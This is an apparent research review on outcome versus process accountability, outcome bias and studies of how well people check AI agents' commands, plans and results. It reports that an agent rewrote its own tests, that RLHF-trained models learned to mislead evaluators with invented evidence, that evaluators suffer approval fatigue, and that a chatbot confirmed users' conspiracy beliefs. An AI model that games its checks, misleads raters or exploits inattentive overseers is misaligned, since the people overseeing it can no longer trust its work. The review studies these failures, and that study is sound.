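*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the tournament and the phone study. Overall, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability than under process accountability, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six experiments with complex tasks, performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, while in the three with simple tasks it was 0.96 higher under process accountability.

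The split between complex and simple tasks roughly fits the phone study and the tournament, but the figures are unreliable. Results still varied much more than chance would explain within each group, so complexity accounts for only part of the disagreement. The two nursing doctoral students who rated the tasks classed the phone study as complex, even though de Langhe and colleagues had deliberately included a simple version. Sharon and colleagues also left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's paper because it did not report enough data.

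Their list of experiments also appears to contain errors. It shows 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability in one experiment, which would make a comparison impossible. It gives another experiment the same group sizes as the tournament, 207 and 215. The listed numbers add up to 1,362 participants, but the paper reports 1,080.

### Rating a decision by its luck

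A well-known drawback of evaluating people by their outcomes is that good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed.

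Students who read about both results could remember their first rating and repeat it, which probably made the difference smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues therefore repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people who each read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Everyone knew about the 8 percent risk, so the result gave them no information about whether the decision had been sensible.

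Baron and Hershey found the same bias in judgments of simple gambles. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People who judge an action before seeing its results cannot make this error, which is the main argument for collecting judgments early.

People do not always recognise outcome bias as a mistake. Most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count. The 44 who said outcomes should not count still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked also said that outcomes should not count, but those seven gave higher ratings after successes too.

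Outcomes are useful evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of a hospital's surgeons are careful and lose 8 percent of their patients, while the other half are careless and lose 24 percent. If a patient dies, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 50 to 75 percent. Baron and Hershey make the same point, which is why they gave their participants all the relevant information in advance.

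Luck also matters less when someone makes the same decision many times. Suppose evaluators rate every successful operation 1.81 and every failed one 0.45, whatever the risk. An operation that kills 8 percent of patients will average 1.70, and one that kills 30 percent will average 1.40. The averages rank the two operations correctly, even though the individual ratings are unfair.

### Following the rules without thinking

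Judging people by their methods avoids rewarding or punishing them for luck, but they may follow approved methods without asking whether those methods work. Patil and colleagues describe how process accountability can become a ritual in organisations. Employees do what the rules require, and if the result is bad they can say they followed best practice. Virginia Beach's engineers could complete every form in the Corps' manual and still build a barrier that traps rainwater.

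Laboratory experiments may underestimate this danger. Participants usually know that they will have to explain themselves but not what the experimenter considers good reasoning, so the safest course is to think carefully. Employees often know which procedures their manager wants, and following them takes less effort than thinking carefully. Patil and colleagues also point out that process-accountable participants usually expected an interview, whereas some outcome-accountable participants were only offered a bonus for good results. Expecting an interview may have made people try harder because they felt that the experimenter respected their views.

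People can also depart from good rules. In a 1986 experiment that de Langhe describes, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to guess from three course grades whether students had graduated with honours. They told participants that a simple rule, guessing honours for anyone with at least two As, would be right 70 percent of the time. Participants rewarded for accuracy were more likely to abandon the rule, and they did worse. Someone who reversed the rule's answer in a random fifth of cases would be right 62 percent of the time instead of 70.

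In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found that in changing conditions, process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules and outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. Which error does more harm depends on how good the rules are, because conformity does little harm in an organisation with excellent rules, while an organisation with outdated rules needs people who will break them.

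In all three groups in the forecasting tournament, people who reported using the recommended methods made more accurate forecasts. Process accountability gave people an additional reason to use these methods, but it produced less accurate forecasts than outcome accountability did. The methods may have correlated with accuracy partly because careful forecasters chose to use them. If so, rewarding everyone for using them would not make everyone careful.

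### When the person rating an AI system is accountable

An AI company could ask its evaluators to explain their ratings, or it could score them on how well the answers they approved turned out. The accountability experiments apply fairly naturally to evaluators because the subjects were people, although none were people who rate AI systems.

Explanations are most likely to help when evaluators can check each feature of an answer, such as its arithmetic or spelling, separately. They may help less when the value of one feature depends on another. For example, a confident tone makes a correct answer more useful and a wrong answer more dangerous. An evaluator who gives points for confidence and accuracy separately would miss this.

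The effect also depends on whom evaluators answer to and when they learn that they must. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He thinks accountability helps when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Sluga explains that people tend to move towards an audience's views if they know them, and tend to defend a decision if they learn only afterwards that they must justify it.

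Accountability can also make groups less likely to agree. *Do the Right Thing*, a paper on an experiment that simulated an advertising meeting, describes how managers may favour the style of reasoning their own colleagues respect. Research staff may prefer numbers, for instance, while creative staff prefer empathy and personal judgment. If a company asked programmers and teachers to justify their ratings of the same AI answers, the ratings might be more carefully argued but agree less.

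These findings suggest that a company should tell evaluators in advance that they will have to explain their judgments, and should hide which answers it prefers. It can hide its preferences only in part, because evaluators need some guidance about what counts as a good answer. An evaluator who knows that the company wants a friendly chatbot may approve a flattering answer and write a good justification for it.

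The company could also ask evaluators to predict something checkable, such as whether a piece of code will pass a hidden test, and send them their Brier scores. The tournament suggests that frequent scores would improve their forecasts. The scores would not improve their judgment of how much a working program is worth.

### When the AI system is accountable

A developer can instead treat the AI system as the accountable party. Rewarding each step of its reasoning resembles process accountability, while rewarding its results resembles outcome accountability. Rewards for results can come from an automatic test or from hindsight feedback, which evaluators give after seeing real or simulated results.

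This comparison is looser because psychologists explain the effects of accountability on people partly by stress, attention and the wish for approval, and AI training need not produce anything similar. But an AI system can learn, through reward hacking, to satisfy a measure of good process without reasoning well. In the tournament, forecasters held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive explanations and made the least accurate forecasts. An AI system trained on evaluators' approval of its explanations could likewise become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

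The tournament's evidence for outcome accountability also applies only partly to AI agents. Forecasters could not change the events they were scored on, such as whether North Korea tested a missile, but an AI agent can sometimes change the result that determines its reward, as the model that rewrote its own tests did. Rewarding outcomes is safer when the agent cannot influence how the developer measures them.

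Training uses many examples, so ordinary good and bad luck tends to average out, but rare disasters may never happen during training. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 90 percent chance that none will occur in 1,000 trials, and a system rewarded only for results would then receive no penalty for the risk. An evaluator who judged the proposed action could object before anything went wrong, if they noticed the danger.

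## How well people check the steps, plans and finished work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Its user may have to judge a single step before the agent takes it, a plan before the agent starts, or the finished work. Verdicts on steps and plans are action judgments, while a verdict on finished work is closer to an end-state judgment, although the user can usually look up how the agent did it. Researchers who test these judgments often know which commands, plans or answers are bad, so they can measure accuracy directly.

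### Single steps

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either switched the requests off or told the program not to ask again about commands to the operating system.

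A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If only 1 in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect judge would approve 99 percent. To find out how people respond to bad commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

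About 17 percent refused the command when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. This fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

The test measures attention as much as judgment. A tester refuses a dangerous command only after reading it and recognising the danger, so

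chance of refusing = chance of reading × chance of recognising the danger once read

Testers may have refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands because they didn't read most of them or because they didn't recognise the danger. The rate would be the same if they read about 15 percent of the commands and recognised 90 percent of those, or if they read every command and recognised 13.6 percent. The fall in the refusal rate during a session suggests that attention was the problem, since programmers are unlikely to forget so quickly what a dangerous command looks like. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, which may explain part of the fall.

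The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

The result therefore suggests that many approvals involve hardly any thought, but it is only weak evidence that people misjudge dangerous actions when they think about them. Testers approved the dangerous command 86 percent of the time, not much less often than users approve requests in general, so a system trained on such approvals would get only a faint signal that the command was bad. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on tired people's approvals could also reward an agent for plans and summaries that are easy to skim.

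### Plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans. People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. A plan comes up less often and covers more work, so it is more worth reading carefully.

But users may reject a plan without having found a fault in it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Many of the developers draft plans together with the agent. They ask why it proposed two classes instead of one, add requirements they had thought too obvious to mention, and sometimes write the most important lines of code themselves. A developer working this way may reject a plan just to get another draft. The 39 percent also doesn't show how many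 of the accepted plans were bad.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with an AI agent that ran on GPT-3.5 and acted only in a simulation. The researchers had already assessed the agent's plans, of which three were sound and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

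People trusted most plans, whether sound or flawed. Across the four groups, their trust therefore matched the quality of the plan in 75 to 97 percent of cases when the plan was sound, but in only 3 to 27 percent when it was flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor step in later.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs the agent got right |
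|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 89 percent of people still trusted the plan.

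Two other rows show why judgments of plans are hard to score. The credit card plan fell short of the researchers' standard, but the agent usually paid the bill correctly, so people who trusted the plan were scored as mistaken even though they were mostly right about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Anyone who approves a plan therefore has to predict both whether it would work and whether the agent will follow it properly.

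Experienced developers often skip that second prediction. Several whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the output by how good the plan looked. Such an account can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that listed "click July 4th" among its actions while booking a trip, although the screenshot showed that it had selected 9 July.

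Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but lowered that of the sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The alarms were correct in 75 to 82 percent of cases when people could edit the plan, compared with 89 to 95 percent when they could not. People may assume that a plan needs changes when they are given the option to edit it.

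Stepping in while the agent worked clearly helped with one task, the trip to Japan, where success rose from 3–6 percent to 22–23 percent. The agent made its mistake on that task after the planning stage, when it chose an itinerary, and people could compare that choice with the request.

These participants checked plans for errands someone else had made up, whereas Claude Code users usually know what they want from their own projects. That may partly explain why the programmers rejected plans so much more readily. Current agents also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but that gives their users less practice at spotting a bad plan.

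### Finished work

A person who waits for the result no longer has to predict what the agent will do, but still has to notice if the result is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this at Microsoft, with 12 people in each. The agent, Magentic-UI, looks things up in a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

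In the initial study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive.

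The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants spotted 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. The flowchart did worst even though it showed the most about the agent's process. But the samples were small (9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23), and each display came with different questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones.

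Six of the 12 people wrote that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One of them added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a misread price, which a summary of the steps won't show.

But the process was useful to some people. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the question required. People who used the specification also felt lost without the context, and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart.

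In the last study, the researchers compared the original display with a new design that linked a specification to the full record. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the original (g = −0.65). Over all answers, the reduction in time was smaller (g = −0.29). With so few participants, either difference could be due to chance.

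Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18), or two more correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display.

Among people who missed an error, average confidence also rose with the new design, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 (g = 0.85). The display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

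Programmers in another study were also often confident in defective code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Their code had to pass basic tests before they could submit it, and they knew the tests did not cover every requirement. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

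In 65 of these 71 failures, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have.

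In 35 cases, people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. The people who clicked through dangerous commands may not have read them, whereas many of these programmers did look but did not know what to look for.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one trouble-free task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Some of the 17 developers interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would make such defects easy to miss.

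People in these studies seem to have judged results better than proposed actions, but the gap may come from time and effort and have little to do with which one they were judging. People refused 14 percent of the dangerous commands, and between 10 and 21 percent of the people in the table above doubted each flawed plan. By comparison, people caught about half of the wrong answers in Microsoft's last study and fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects. But those checking results spent about four minutes on each answer and between six and eleven on a typical program, and checking was their main task, while the testers saw the dangerous command in the middle of other work.

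### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that people should check an agent's work during the task, because the finished spreadsheet doesn't show the agent's decisions and a cell with a wrong formula looks like any other. Their agent, Pista, stops after each step and shows the formula it used and the cells it changed. The user can ask why, correct that step alone, or try an alternative and compare the two. People therefore judge an action and its immediate result together.

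Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They understood Pista's work better, giving an average of 4.4 relevant details when they explained it afterwards, compared with 2.9 for the other version. Twelve felt more ownership of the spreadsheet with Pista.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. People met 53 percent of the requirements with Pista and 50 percent without it, and an average session turned up 2.1 problems instead of 1.8. With 16 people, differences of that size could easily be chance, and the software itself had flagged some of the problems. The evidence that people caught errors a later review would have missed comes mainly from interviews. One participant, for example, said a result would have been zero if they had not gone back to look at a discrepancy. Pista also suggested questions to ask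 and listed decisions for the user to settle in advance, so working step by step may not account for all the benefits.

Taking part can also make people too trusting. One participant said they felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted Pista more. That is reasonable if they had already checked each step well, but it resembles the false confidence that Microsoft's new display produced.

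### How often to ask

Frequent checks catch mistakes before the agent builds on them, but each check takes time. Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people deal with agents' errors and repeatedly saw them start by checking whether the result looked right. If it didn't, the participants went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. The researchers' algorithm estimates how long this process will take for every possible set of checkpoints and picks the fastest set.

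A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils every later step until someone corrects it. If a person looks after k steps, the expected number of steps to redo is

Σ (1 − pᵐ), summed from m = 1 to k

because the agent has to redo step m if it has gone wrong at or before that step. The table applies this to a task of ten steps with p = 0.9, where redoing a step takes 20 seconds and a check takes 10. It leaves out the time that people need to find the mistake, and the chance that the agent will make new mistakes when it tries again.

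| Checks | Steps to redo, on average | Time spent redoing | Time spent checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 4.1 | 83 s | 10 s | 93 s |
| 2, every five steps | 2.6 | 53 s | 20 s | 73 s |
| 5, every two steps | 1.5 | 29 s | 50 s | 79 s |
| 10, after every step | 1.0 | 20 s | 100 s | 120 s |

Two checks are the fastest option here. But if the agent got 99 percent of its steps right, a single check at the end would take 21 seconds in total and two checks would take 26, so there is less reason to interrupt people as agents improve.

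Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people with simulated agents that shopped online, edited pictures and played a cooking game. At the error rates in the model, the agents would complete a whole task without a mistake about a third of the time. Checking at the scheduled points took 13.5 percent less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from early mistakes, for which the schedule cut the time by about 29 percent. For mistakes near the end, the extra checks made people slightly slower.

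This experiment measured time, not how accurately people judge. The model is based on the assumption that people notice every mistake they look at. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, which gave participants good reason to look carefully. A user whose agent has been right fifty times in a row has less reason to do so. If people pay less attention with each request, the schedule that saves the most time may not catch the most errors.

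Suppose that in the earlier ten-step task, someone who has to approve every step catches only 15 percent of the mistakes. With one mistake expected in ten steps, 0.85 mistakes get through on average. If the same person instead approves two blocks of five steps, and reads carefully enough to catch half of the faulty blocks, only about 0.4 faulty blocks get through on average, because each block has a 41 percent chance of containing a mistake. These catch rates are made up, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that cause other mistakes, but the example shows how asking a person for fewer judgments can improve the quality of those judgments.

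Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether checkers are still paying attention, and giving those who miss them a break or a different task. They argue from earlier research and have not tested these measures on AI agents.

Larger requests help only up to a point, because a large block can hide mistakes that would be obvious in a small one. The developers in the interviews split their tasks into small pieces for this reason. Sabouri and colleagues tested an early version of their agent on eight people, who found very small steps annoying and very large ones hard to follow. The researchers decided that the agent should stop whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on, and they grouped the minor operations behind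 each change into one step. A developer who trains an AI system on people's approval of its actions must also decide what counts as one action.

Involvement in the work also matters, because someone who set the task and followed its progress knows what the result is for. People hired to rate AI systems usually have done neither, so they are more like the participants who trusted almost every plan for someone else's errands than like programmers who send back a plan for their own code.

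## How each kind of judgment can be manipulated

Someone who wants Virginia Beach to approve the storm barrier can change what residents believe the gates will do, change how much residents care about dry streets or an open view, or leave the drawbacks out of the project's description. An AI system trained on ratings may learn to do any of these without anyone intending it.

| Route | Action judgment | End-state judgment |
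|---|---|---|
| Changing beliefs about what will happen | Open, through the forecast q | Mostly closed, because the question states the result |
| Changing values | Open, through the value of results (u) and of the act itself (d) | Open, through u |
| Leaving things out | Open, though judges can supply some likely results themselves | Open, and hard to correct if the description is all they have |

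Exaggerating the gates' chance of success can mislead the forecaster, but it does not change how good a protected city would be. A promoter can also describe a city that the barrier would never produce.

### Changing what people believe

AI systems seem to persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that persuaders who made more checkable claims changed attitudes more, whether they were people or AI systems. When the researchers restricted how much the AI could contribute, it was only about as persuasive as the human experts.

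Because a checkable claim can still be false, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured the number of claims and their accuracy separately. Its researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions for persuading people, so they could compare instructions that produced many claims with those that produced few. The instructions may also have changed the AI's tone, which makes it harder to attribute any persuasion to the claims alone. Both studies measured political attitudes, which mix beliefs with values.

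In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes AI systems mislead people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 47 to 70 percent. The models' answers became hardly any more accurate, but the models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. In a programming task, evaluators' error rate rose from 31 to 46 percent.

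In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. It had cut the stories so short that the model could not work out the answer to about 87 percent of the questions. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

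Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. The original result is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it illustrates what can happen when neither the AI system nor its evaluator has the facts. Even that is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again, the newer model did not learn to exploit the reward model and its accuracy stayed close to chance.

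### Changing what people value

Trolley dilemmas state the results of each choice, so advice about them should mostly affect how people value those results or the act. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a verdict on a trolley case. Among the 767 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, verdicts moved towards the advice. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

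In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible by giving 1,269 people advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. Some read a recommendation with an argument, and others read only the recommendation.

| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to |
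|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it shows the gap between the effects of opposite recommendations, but not how far each one moved people from the view they would have held without it. The data are from May 2023, and ChatGPT had stopped recommending either choice in this dilemma by the time the paper came out.

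People do not follow such advice on everything. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found across two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. But it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Both changes were still there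 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had avoided moral topics.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. Ratings of the acts people discussed with the neutral chatbot still averaged about 5.4, but an average near the middle would not reveal such drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift. Only 26 people contributed to the comparison that included the strict direction.

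The other experiment measured how much people rely on rules and on results. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from overall welfare. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act served a greater good, and in the other half it did not. The standard calculation is

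U = share of harmful acts rejected without a greater good − share rejected with one

D = share rejected with a greater good / (1 − U)

The U score measures concern for results, and the D score measures attachment to rules. Someone who rejects 90 percent of the harmful acts that serve no greater good and 50 percent of those that do scores 0.4 on U and 0.83 on D. Among 124 people, each chatbot raised the score it was designed to raise. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on D and 0.73 on U.

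In a second study, 274 Americans also judged 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The chatbot that argued from rules made people more attached to rules, and this was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The chatbot that argued from welfare made people care more about results but had no consistent effect on their verdicts. Lyu and colleagues explain that people who care about results still disagree about what the results will be, whereas people who care about rules tend to avoid endorsing anything that might break one.

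In terms of the earlier model, the rule-based chatbot lowered d(a), which shifts every verdict on an action in the same direction. End-state judgments leave out d(a), so they may resist this kind of influence, but the experiment did not collect any. The link to votes is partly correlational, because people who care more about rules may oppose these policies for other reasons.

### Defending an answer one never gave

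People can also be wrong about what they just said. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor e-mail now appeared to agree that it should.

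The researchers asked people to read these answers aloud and explain them. People noticed 47 percent of the reversals, either at once or when questioned afterwards, and 69 percent of people missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness". People were better at noticing reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31 percent when they had chosen the end of the scale. They noticed reversed principles about as often as reversed issues.

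How often people notice depends on how the researchers make the switch. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12 percent of the false answers in an experiment on paper and 41 percent in one on a computer. This may be because people have seen computers make mistakes but don't expect the answers on a paper form to change.

The false answers can also change later opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report lasting changes in two experiments. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* found that the changes remained a week later and were largest among people who had been free to explain the false answer at length. Asking evaluators to justify their ratings could therefore entrench any errors in the record of those ratings.

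*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the method to AI training. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped their choice for the other answer. Some participants defended the answer they had rejected. Others did not report a switch but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have partly remembered it. Ordinary training would not catch either mistake, because nobody rechecks the ratings. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent.

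### Choosing what to leave out

A description can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a future city has five features that a resident values at +10 each and five at −10 each, for a total of zero. A promoter who can describe only four features can make the city look worth 40, and an opponent can make it look worth −40. A resident who knows that a promoter chose the features can treat omissions as a bad sign, but only if they know what was left out.

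A proposal can also leave things out, such as a step that deletes the only backup. But people can often inspect what an action would affect, for example by opening the file that a command would change. They can also inspect a finished result, such as a spreadsheet. When a future exists only as a written description, they have nothing else to inspect, so omissions probably do the most harm there.

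AI models that stand in for human evaluators have a similar problem, because they usually judge a dispute from the one account they are given. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models 2,939 disputes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 38 percent of the disputes, small edits did not change the verdict but a change in point of view did. The underlying conflict stayed the same, so this was closer to a framing effect than to an omission. Leaving out the other person's reasons might well have a larger effect.

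### Ratings in the moment and signs of regret

Most of these experiments used artificial tasks, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real use. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common and appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The AI usually confirmed what users already suspected and rarely invented false information.

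Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They gave a thumbs-up much less often when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values. In the larger sample, for example, some users sent a partner or relative messages the AI had written, then returned to say that the words were not really theirs.

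This suggests that ratings given before people see the results can favour advice they will regret. But the researchers did not compare the same person's ratings before and after acting. They identified the cases mainly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. People who acted on the advice and were happy with it would not have appeared among them.

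Users who had come to believe something false still gave the AI more thumbs-ups than average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public accusations because of a conspiracy theory the AI had confirmed, and most of those users still believed it. Someone who thinks they have escaped a plot may rate the outcome as highly as they rated the advice.

### Choosing the best-rated option

Ratings can mislead even if nobody tries to influence the judge, because the best-rated of many options tends to be one the judge has overrated.

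Suppose a judge rates n equally good options, and each rating equals the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected overrating of the top option is s × mₙ, where mₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

mₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x.

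| Options compared | Expected overrating if s = 1 | Expected overrating if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.48 |

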